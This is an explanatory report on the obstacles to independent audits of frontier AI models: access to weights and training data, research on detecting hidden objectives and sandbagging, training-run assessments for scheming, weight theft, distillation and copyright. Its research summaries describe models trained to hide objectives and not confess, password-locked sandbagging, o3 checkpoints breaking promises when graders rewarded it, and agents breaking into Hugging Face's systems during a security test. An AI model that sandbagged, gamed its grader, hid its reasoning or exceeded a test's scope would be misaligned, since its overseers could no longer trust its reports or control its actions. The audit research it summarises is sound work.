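# Why third-party audits of frontier AI models are hard to carry out

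## What does an audit or a certificate need in order to work?

A third-party audit of a frontier AI model is a systematic check of the developer's claims or practices by an independent body, which applies stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. Governments, business customers, investors and insurers have reason to want such audits, because the developers of the most capable models do most of the testing themselves and decide how much of the results to publish. Other industries settled a similar problem long ago by having accountants examine company books and laboratories test electrical goods. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe how this practice might be applied to AI. They judged that auditing in the full sense they describe did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though a growing field of outside testing did.

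### The model, its weights and the product

An AI model of this kind is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers called weights, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the function again. In training, a computer starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them many times so that the output comes closer to a set of examples or earns a better score. The training data are the text, images, practice tasks and feedback used to make these adjustments.

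The weights determine how the model behaves, but a person learns almost nothing from reading the numbers. Anyone with a copy can run the model or change it by training it further. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.

Brundage and colleagues call a general-purpose model "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, so a model can lose that label without changing. In May 2026, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. All three are closed models, which means the company keeps the weights to itself and customers use the model through a chat page or a programming interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which removes much of the problem of access.

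Hurel and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, which is the model together with its user interface, data pipelines, safety filters and the setting in which people use it. Customers always use a system. If a chatbot declines to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the company may have trained the model to refuse, or a separate filter may have caught the question before it reached the model. The customer sees the same refusal either way, but a thief who steals the model's weights gets the model without the filter. One model can also be used in many products with different risks, so a finding about one product does not automatically hold for another, or for the model they share.

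### Evaluation, verification, audit, certification, accreditation

People in the field often use these words as if they were interchangeable. A car helps to keep them apart.

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Measuring a car's stopping distance is an evaluation, but someone else has to decide whether that distance is short enough. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, as when a buyer compares the mileage on a car's dashboard with its service records. In AI, it might mean checking a company's claim about how much computing power it used in training.

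In an audit, a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that the information is accurate, or that the organisation meets the standards that apply to it. For example, an outside examiner might audit a garage by comparing its job sheets, tools and staff training with the servicing rules. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the vocabulary of such checks, the requirements have to be defined before the audit begins.

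Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified requirements. A roadworthiness certificate is one example. ISO/IEC calls the statement a declaration when the maker issues it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI companies have already certified their information security under schemes known as ISO and SOC 2. Those certificates cover how a company protects its data and computers, but not what its models can or will do.

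Accreditation is a third party's statement that a testing or certifying body is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. For example, a transport authority in effect accredits a garage when it approves it to issue roadworthiness certificates.

Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a third party is independent of whoever provides the thing being examined and has no interest in it as a user. A customer who checks a supplier is a second party. A consultant who acts for the company and under its control is doing first-party work, even if the consultant belongs to a separate firm.

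Most of what outsiders now do with frontier models is evaluation. Six organisations come up again and again:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an independent research organisation that measures, among other things, how far AI systems can carry out substantial tasks.
- Apollo Research tests for scheming, which means that a model covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend.
- Transluce is a research laboratory that builds tools for studying how AI models behave and what happens inside them.
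- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on auditing itself; Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, is based there.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that, by Hurel and colleagues' account, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a government body that has tested models before release and has voluntary testing agreements with developers; since 2025 its mandate has centred on national security.

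### How accountants audit a company's books

The managers close the books on a fixed date and prepare financial statements that show what the company owns, owes and has earned. They follow published accounting rules, so managers, auditors and investors know in advance what counts as revenue or debt.

An auditor from an outside firm receives records that the public never sees, such as ledgers, contracts and bank statements, and interviews staff. Because nobody can check every transaction in a large company, the auditor takes samples. The auditor also looks for evidence from outside the company, for instance by asking the bank to confirm a balance. Another task is to examine internal controls, the company's procedures for guarding against mistakes and theft, such as a rule that whoever approves a payment may not also make it. Where controls are weak, the auditor tests more of the figures.

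A financial audit ends with a written opinion. Investors see the opinion and the financial statements, but the ledgers stay private. Brundage and colleagues most want to borrow this feature, because it lets outsiders rely on a conclusion without seeing the confidential information behind it. They propose treating system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about their new models, as the counterpart of financial statements, and safety and security measures as the counterpart of internal controls.

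The opinion gives "reasonable assurance", which is a high degree of confidence and well short of a guarantee. Much of the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud. Brundage and colleagues call the difference an "expectations gap" and concede that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. That is easy to understand, since a fraudster prepares the evidence as well as the claim. (Their proposed AI Assurance Levels are a four-step scale for stating how much confidence a particular AI audit supports.)

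Auditors also need oversight. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board sets auditing standards, registers and inspects audit firms, and disciplines those that do poor work. Securities law also requires companies listed in the United States to file audited accounts every year.

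### How a laboratory certifies an electrical product

Suppose an American manufacturer hopes to sell an electric coffee maker to offices. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, requires independent approval for many kinds of electrical equipment used at work. Private laboratories recognised by OSHA give that approval. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the process roughly as follows.

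1. A standards organisation publishes a safety standard for the type of product. OSHA does not write these standards, though it decides which are appropriate.
2. The manufacturer approaches a laboratory, which quotes a price and a timetable and lists the samples and documents it needs.
3. The laboratory tests the samples against the standard. It must be completely independent of manufacturers, sellers and the employers who will use the product, and it may certify only against standards for which OSHA has recognised it.
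4. If the samples pass, the laboratory authorises the manufacturer to put the laboratory's registered mark on the product.
5. The laboratory goes on inspecting actual production. It has tested a handful of coffee makers, and its mark will appear on all of them.
6. OSHA audits the laboratories regularly, and each must apply to renew its recognition every five years. OSHA's inspectors also look for the mark when they visit workplaces.

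The choice of standard in step 1 limits what an assessment can show. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a US government primer, gives the example of a coffee pot. If the standard covers the cord but not the heating element, it cannot support confidence that the pot is electrically safe, however carefully the laboratory applies it.

OSHA has authority over employers but not manufacturers. It cannot require a manufacturer to have a coffee maker certified before selling it, but it can fine an office for using an unapproved one. Manufacturers pay for certification because their customers need the mark.

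Europe's CE mark works differently because it is the manufacturer's own declaration that the product meets the rules. The manufacturer must still test the product, keep technical documents and accept legal responsibility. Brundage and colleagues write that for high-risk products, an accredited outside body must also review the design, run tests and report on them. Carnahan and Phelps's rule of thumb is that a declaration is enough if failure would have mild consequences, or if the authorities can punish the seller of a faulty product or remove the product from the market.

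### Five requirements, and how a frontier model strains them

Accountants and testing laboratories do different daily work but follow similar procedures. In Carnahan and Phelps's general description, someone gathers evidence about an object, decides whether it meets set requirements, and issues a statement, which often needs further checks to stay valid. Audits and certificates both need five things to work: a fixed object to examine, agreed criteria, access to evidence, a competent and independent examiner, and a consequence for failure. All five are harder to secure for a frontier model.

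An audit or certificate needs an object that stays the same. An accountant examines a year that is over, and a laboratory tests samples of a coffee maker on the understanding that the factory will keep making the same one. AI companies, by contrast, adjust their models, filters and surrounding software after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Gomez and colleagues cite an interval of roughly 110 days between major model releases. An auditor could reach a sound conclusion about one checkpoint when customers are already using a different version. Even repeating a company's own test may require a near-identical version of the model, which is often hard to obtain, according to the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body.

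**An audit or a certificate needs agreed criteria.** A good criterion combines a threshold with a way of testing for it. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard for a water pipe might state the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test this. Frontier AI has no such agreed criteria. For example, there is no agreement on how much help with making a biological weapon is too much for a model to give, or on which test would measure it. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such evaluations lack technical standards and that results from different assessors are therefore hard to compare. An auditor can instead check a company against its own promises, but these may have little substance. Brundage and colleagues imagine a company whose only claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system", which an auditor could verify while learning almost nothing.

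Auditors need access to evidence. A laboratory testing a coffee maker can take it apart, but most outside evaluators of frontier models have only black-box access, meaning that they can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. They cannot see the weights, the training data or the records of how the company made its decisions. According to Hurel and colleagues, developers restrict access because they fear leaks and theft, which leaves evaluators without the information they need for a proper assessment.

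**An audit or certificate needs a competent and independent examiner.** With frontier models, it is hard to find both qualities together because the people who understand a model best tend to work for the company that built it. The Frontier Model Forum stresses the deep knowledge of internal teams and says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Those few depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and dependence on the client compromised Enron's auditors. At the start of 2026, frontier AI auditors also had no equivalent of OSHA's recognition of laboratories, and Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that the field set up an accreditation programme.

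**Failure must have a consequence.** A certifier can suspend or withdraw its certificate, which hurts the manufacturer because buyers need the mark. A company that fails an outside test of its frontier model, or declines to take one, can often release the model anyway. Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that participation in outside assessment was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers. Voluntary schemes can grow very large where buyers avoid unmarked goods. For example, the mark of Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, appears on 22 billion products a year. But Brundage and colleagues add that product testing has often needed a legal mandate to bring in every manufacturer.

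## What can an auditor learn from weights and training data that the finished product does not show?

An outsider who tests a chatbot by typing questions sees only what a customer sees. The company's engineers can also inspect the model's internal calculations, alter its weights, run copies saved earlier in training and search its training data. An auditor with the same access would learn more, but how much more depends heavily on the question being investigated, and researchers have only recently begun to measure it.

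### Black box, grey box, white box, outside the box

Most of these terms come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI and added the last one.

When a model answers, the text passes through a stack of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The last step gives every possible next fragment of text a score, called a logit, which software converts into a probability. Engineers can compute gradients, which show how much the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. Fine-tuning is extra training on a small set of examples.

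| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to the auditor's inputs | Run test questions; search for harmful answers by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as probabilities or some activations | Calculate how likely an answer is; use the probabilities to guide an attack |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune | Compute attacks from gradients; study internal mechanisms; retrain the model to bring out dormant abilities |
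| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, deployment details, internal test results | Check data and methods; trace a fault to its source; choose better tests |

Even the modest step from black-box to grey-box access can help an auditor. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 50,000 attempts. An auditor who tries a thousand times will probably never see it, but one who can read the model's output probabilities can calculate the chance of that answer directly.

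Outside-the-box access is separate from access to the model itself, so an auditor could read every training document and still be unable to query the model.

Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy the weights. With this access, an auditor can use every testing technique on their list that is possible with full white-box access.

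### The case against judging a model only by its answers

Casper and colleagues' argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Nobody can try every input. Testers have to guess which inputs are worth trying, and this has proved unreliable for finding failures that typical test sets miss. Examples are jailbreaks, which are prompts that talk a model out of its refusals, and backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger.
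2. Nobody can take a black box apart. Engineers normally test components separately, but a black-box auditor sees the model and its filters working together and cannot tell how the model would behave if a filter failed.
3. The result depends on the questions. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. A developer who knows the questions can also adjust the answers to them and leave the flaw in place.
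4. Outputs alone are a poor basis for explaining a decision. This matters in places such as the European Union, where people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation.
5. Access to the internals allows stronger methods. With gradients, software can calculate which change to a prompt brings a harmful answer closer, where a black-box attacker has to keep guessing. Interpretability tools look for the part of the calculation that produces a behaviour. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that the model does not normally display.
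6. Some faults begin outside the model. With the training data and the development records, an auditor can trace a problem to a dataset or a decision, and can see where further tests would be most useful.

They conclude that readers cannot interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had, and that auditors who promise more scrutiny need deeper access.

While lobbying over a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

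The first four points about the limits of questioning are hard to dispute. The claim about stronger methods needs more evidence, because a better tool may not be enough for an auditor with a small team and three weeks to find more.

### Three levels of access

A contract between a company and an auditor needs to define access more exactly than "white-box" does. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what the auditor can do with the model, what the company tells the auditor about it, and how long the auditor has. It combines these into three Access Levels, which are unrelated to Brundage and colleagues' Assurance Levels.

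| Level | Model | Information | Time | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access before release, including saved checkpoints, a version without refusal training, the model's written reasoning, and filters the auditor can switch off | Topics included in and excluded from the training data; the standing instructions given to the model; safeguards and how well they perform; brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days | "Best practice" |
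| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, probabilities, and control over how software picks each fragment | Adds a detailed account of how the company ran its tests | At least 20 working days | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and fine-tuning towards any goal the auditor specifies | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 working days | "More innovative" |

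The right-hand column refers to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access and names these three standards, but does not specify what each requires. The match is based on Charnock and colleagues' interpretation. They warn that the Code can be read in other ways and that following best practice may not be enough to comply with it.

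AL1 gives an auditor far more than the public gets. If a company has trained its model to refuse questions about pathogens, an auditor can use the version without that training to see what the model can explain once somebody gets past the refusals. The border between the levels is not firm. For instance, Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box.

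The three parts of access also affect one another. An auditor with only a week has little use for a thousand pages of internal reports, because there is no time to read them. Access to probabilities saves time, because the auditor needs fewer samples to get a statistically solid result. Charnock and colleagues still doubt that one part can replace another. In their example, a backdoor may be easy to detect with white-box access and very hard without it, even for an auditor who has the full dataset.

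### Games with a planted secret

To measure whether deeper access helps auditors, researchers have to know what there is to find. Nobody knows that about a commercial model, so researchers plant a secret in a model of their own and ask auditors who have not been told the secret to find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents about the preferences of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the model then behaved in line with those preferences. In effect, its hidden objective was to please the scorer. Three of the four teams that investigated the model had its weights and training data, and all three uncovered the objective. The fourth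 team could only query the model and did not find the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this difference as evidence about access.

This shows that weights and data together can be enough to find an aim that questioning missed, but all three successful teams had both, so we can't tell which of the two helped them find it. The game also used one model with one objective, and only one team worked without the weights and data, so luck and skill may explain part of the difference. A fault that researchers install deliberately may also be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident.

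In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the game on a much larger scale. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and gave each version one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent that questioned each model, with or without one extra tool, and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

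With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It had a helper model write many pieces of raw text, outside the usual conversation format, for the target to continue. White-box tools, which do use the internals, helped less. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference. One tool, which adjusts the activations to make the model more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

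These results suggest that deeper access does not always produce a better audit. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often used a tool too little, could not tell useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into a hypothesis. A skilled human team might have learned more from the same tools. The experiment also tested no tool for searching the training data, so it does not show whether data helped the three successful teams in Marks and colleagues' game more than weights did.

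The way researchers plant a secret also affects how easy it is to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to find biases planted in a set of models. With black-box tools, the agent succeeded more often on models that put their bias into words more often, with a correlation of 0.79. An auditing method can therefore look good because the planted secrets were easy to find.

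A model can also hide an ability by sandbagging, which means performing badly on a test on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team built models that showed their full ability only when given a password, and a blue team had to work out which of five models were sandbagging. The blue team got one right, and two when the rules allowed it to train the models. White-box probes looked promising, but the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

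Training was much better at removing the sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the relevant task brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. An auditor may therefore be able to find out what a model can do without establishing whether it was hiding anything. According to the study, models that sandbag because of their own reasoning may be harder to unlock than models locked with a password.

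### How much access, data and computing power?

Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor with little access could make up for it with more queries or more computing power, a question often left out of the debate about access. They set up three audit tasks in which a small neural network, called a probe, played the auditor. They trained the probe on cases with known answers and scored it on new ones. They varied the layers it could see, the number of queries it had and its size, which stood for computing power, and ran every combination 64 times.

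The target models in the first task were 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes. The probe had to estimate each one's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If a classifier gives one group an average score of 0.62 and the other 0.50, for example, the gap is 0.12. The researchers trained some classifiers to have wide gaps and others narrow ones.

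Access to the hidden layers mattered little here, reducing the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, so anyone who collects enough outputs can estimate it.

In the second task, which used 1,500 small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues imagined a developer who cheats by answering the auditor's question with the model's response to a different one. They picked a substitute that reversed the answer and still looked plausible. They scored the probe using AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

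With the answers alone, the probe scored about 0.5 however many queries it made, which made the audit worthless. Adding the logit raised the average score by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. These gains bring the average to only about 0.7, though that includes probes with very little data. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it carries the most information about which question the model really received. A developer who also forged the activations would be harder to catch, but the experiment did not simulate this.

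In the third task, the probe had to recognise lies told by four open-weight language models (Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B). A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. Nearly all the benefit of access to hidden layers came from the one nearest the output, which raised the score by 0.13 on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less.

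Goyal and colleagues call resources "fungible" if an auditor can give up some of one and get the same quality back with more of another. The lie detector offers a worked example:

- With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, the probe scored 0.92.
- With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, it scored 0.90.
- With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98.

Thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer. If a company refused to reveal activations, an auditor could ask for more queries instead and lose little on this task. But how well extra queries replaced activations varied between models. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so an auditor who relied on results from Gemma to decide how many queries to run on Mistral would collect too little evidence.

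Those scores also depend on knowing what kind of lie to expect, and a real auditor does not know in advance how a model might lie. With the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other types. On one unfamiliar type, in which a model deliberately gives a different answer from its usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More data often made performance on new types slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too, perhaps because the probes had learned the peculiarities of their training examples.

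Charnock and colleagues' doubt that one form of access can replace another fits these results better than it first appears. Queries can replace access to internals when the answer is spread across many outputs, as a fairness gap is, but not when the outputs contain no trace of it, as in the cheating task. Goyal and colleagues also gave their auditors no access beyond reading activations. None could fine-tune the target or read its training data, so the finding of "diminishing returns" applies only to looking at more layers.

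### Examining the training run

The model a company releases is the last of many versions. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that auditors should also examine the earlier ones and what happened between versions.

Apollo reasons that a scheming model can escape detection only if two conditions both hold. The model has to avoid visibly alarming actions while its developers are in control, and people have to understand its reasoning too poorly to predict what it would do in other situations. A test of the final model works as long as one of these conditions fails. Apollo worries that both may hold by the end of training, even though one failed earlier. For example, a model might write openly about gaming its scores midway through training, and later training might stop it from writing about this while it continues to game them.

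Apollo thinks it likely that scheming is easier to detect during training, but is "very uncertain". It acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a schemer of this kind emerge in practice. It also plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it would benefit from demand for them.

It proposes three tiers of access.

- **Checkpoint evaluations.** The auditor tests copies of the model saved during training. The company can run a fixed set of tests on the auditor's behalf, or let the auditor question the copies directly, which is more useful because the auditor can follow up on a strange answer. The main risk for the company is that a competitor could use large quantities of the model's raw reasoning to train an imitation.
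- **Data inspections.** The auditor reads the training examples, then the practice tasks and the programs that score them, and finally the model's recorded attempts. This can show whether the company's own training rewarded the bad behaviour. It can also show whether one faulty dataset was to blame, which is fairly easy to fix, or a pressure that ran through hundreds of practice tasks. To make sense of the attempts, however, the auditor has to learn details of the company's methods, and a person can pass those on in a few sentences.
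- **Process reviews.** The company hands over a record of what it noticed during training and what it changed in response. Suppose its engineers see alarming reasoning and add some examples with nicer-looking reasoning, then do the same again a month later. Each correction may be sensible, but after enough of them the company may have taught the model to keep its reasoning out of sight. A redacted log would reveal few secrets. The difficulty is that nobody yet knows how much correction is too much.

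An incident in July 2026 shows what an auditor misses without such records. During a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), OpenAI later found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had reinforced the cheating. METR's outside reviewers could not check this because the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

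Højmark and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI tested checkpoints from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They asked whether the model behaved well because its developers wanted it to or because the grader, the program that scores it, rewarded good behaviour. These two explanations are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards what the developers want.

The researchers therefore made two copies of each checkpoint. They fine-tuned one on invented documents claiming that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents claiming the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed that tool to finish.

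| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the documents said the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when they said it rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

MINT Research reports this result as 40% at the earlier checkpoint and 87% at the later one, but the gap between the two copies matters more. The 87% alone might only mean that the later checkpoint breaks promises readily. The other copy's rate of 9% shows that the model's honesty depended heavily on what the documents had taught it about the grader. The gap also widened in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports.

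The experiment supports part of Apollo's argument, because an auditor with a single checkpoint could not have discovered that the tendency grew during training. But the tendency was strongest late in the run, so the experiment does not show a warning sign that appears midway and then vanishes. The run also included no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that customers used. And the method requires a lot of access. For another part of the study, the researchers fine-tuned 36 versions of each checkpoint.

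### Which questions need weights, training data or neither

| Audit question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does the product treat two groups differently on average? | Enough queries |
| Did the company follow its own safety procedures? | Internal records |
| What could the model do if someone removed its refusals or retrained it? | A version without refusals, and fine-tuning |
| Are the answers that the auditor receives genuine? | Activations |
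| Does the model have a backdoor or a hidden objective? | White-box access, preferably with the training data |
| Did the company train on private, copyrighted or test material? | Training data |
| How did a harmful tendency arise, and did the company remove it or only hide it? | Checkpoints, training data and a log of the company's decisions |

The evidence for these answers is uneven. Experiments support the entries on fairness, genuine answers and hidden abilities, but only in small or artificial models. The evidence on hidden objectives comes mainly from one game, in which the teams with both weights and data succeeded. AuditBench suggests that auditors should try clever questioning first, because it takes fewer resources and often works better. Apollo Research still warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify companies' claims about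 loss of control.

The case for examining training data rests mostly on logic, because a finished model contains no list of what it learned from. Goyal and colleagues note that researchers have extracted some training text from commercial models with ordinary queries. Extraction can prove that a document was in the data, but a failure to extract it does not prove that it was absent.

None of the questions in the table requires the auditor to take a copy of the weights. Fine-tuning the model, computing gradients and recording activations all use the weights, but they can be done on the company's own machines.

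## Why do AI companies withhold weights and training data, and which reasons apply to a confidential auditor?

An AI company has good reasons not to publish its weights or training data, but an auditor only needs to see them in confidence. If the auditor has passed a background check and can be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, the remaining risk depends on what the auditor sees. The main danger with weights is that somebody copies them, whereas training data and methods can cause harm as soon as somebody reads them.

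### A copy of the weights is the whole product

A frontier model's weights are expensive to produce but easy to use once stolen. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars each. They relied on research from 2024, so the figure is probably too low by now. The weights are stored in a file, and a thief who copies it needs only suitable computers to run the finished model. The owner cannot recall the copy or switch it off.

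In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Of the cases that Hurel and colleagues collected, this comes closest to an auditor leaking a model, because Meta had chosen the recipients. But Meta gave them copies of the model, which an audit does not require.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Hurel and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used cheap fine-tuning to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a later Meta model. They also cite WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals whose maker claimed to have fine-tuned an open-weight model on data about malware. A company can close the account of a customer who misuses its chatbot, but it cannot cut off someone running a stolen copy of the model.

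Hurel and colleagues think competitors and people working for states are the most likely to steal models. Public evidence is limited. The researchers warn that companies disclose few incidents and that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical, and their main example of model theft involves no stolen file. They rate the risk of theft as high if an outsider can read the weights and medium if the outsider can only send queries. A high rating means that the theft would be much harder without that access. Google supported the project, which based these ratings on expert workshops and published research, and the researchers call the ratings indicative.

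The fear of theft partly applies to a confidential auditor, because a spy could steal even an honest auditor's passwords or laptops. This is a strong argument against sending the auditor a copy of the weights or training data, but a much weaker one against letting the auditor run tests on the company's own machines.

Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change the weights to be the riskiest kind of access overall, because an intruder could use it to plant a backdoor. A backdoor matters less if the auditor works on a separate test copy that the company never offers to customers and deletes afterwards.

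### Rivals can learn from a model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company might send millions of questions to a rival's model and train its own model to imitate the answers. Developers also distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of distilling its Claude models. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Anthropic counted more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. The average was roughly 670 exchanges per account, so a single account might not have looked suspicious. OpenAI complained to a congressional committee about DeepSeek the same month. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI also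 accused Moonshot in September.

The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name six Chinese companies and allege that these companies have taken billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

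China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as common practice (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Computer Weekly reports that many people accuse the American developers themselves of training on other people's data without permission. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* also points out that outsiders do not know how much of the ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model came from distillation and how much from its engineers' ingenuity.

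Even if every allegation is true, distillation is a poor reason to keep an auditor away from the weights, because distillers use the kind of access that companies sell to customers. It is a better reason to be careful with outputs that customers do not normally see, such as a model's raw reasoning, which the agencies say distillers try to extract. But an auditor the company can identify is easier to monitor than thousands of fake accounts. Hurel and colleagues recommend a contract that strictly forbids auditors from logging data for distillation.

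Defences against distillation could mislead outside testers. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. A researcher who tests a model without the company's cooperation could easily fit this description, and would then be measuring altered answers without knowing it.

### "Proprietary" is a weak reason to refuse an auditor

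The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on what they make public, and its December 2025 edition covers Anthropic, among others. The first 18 indicators all concern training data, and Anthropic met 3 of them, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. It received credit for describing how it acquires data, how website owners can block its crawler and how it notifies users whose data it trains on.

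Anthropic did not disclose the size of its dataset, even to one significant figure, or the proportions of different languages in it. For 11 of the 15 indicators it missed, the company replied that some or all of the information was proprietary.

The Index measures public disclosure, so a low score does not show what Anthropic would let a confidential auditor see. The word "proprietary" can also cover a wide range of information. Anthropic used it for both the mix of languages, which would help a rival fairly little, and its techniques for processing data, which might help a rival a lot.

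A general appeal to trade secrecy does not justify refusing a confidential auditor. Trade-secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and showing it to someone under a confidentiality agreement does not normally end that protection. To justify a refusal, the company has to name a harm that the agreement would not prevent.

### Copyright claims

Copyright gives companies a more concrete reason to withhold training data. Authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for using their books without permission, and a judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them in a permanent library, according to AI Central's *Just Take the Cash*. The judge held that fair use did not protect this library. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026)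 explains that he left open whether fair use could protect pirated copies used only for training.

Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, roughly $3,000 for each of about 482,000 works, and a judge gave it final approval in July 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026) calls it the largest copyright settlement in US history. About 350 authors opted out, some because they hoped to win more on their own.

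Under the settlement, authors whose books Anthropic used can still sue if those books are not on the court-approved list, according to Reason's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement Sets a Bad Precedent* (2026). A complete inventory of a company's training data would therefore identify people who might sue it.

Nobody can yet say how strong their cases would be. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) sets out rulings that point in different directions:

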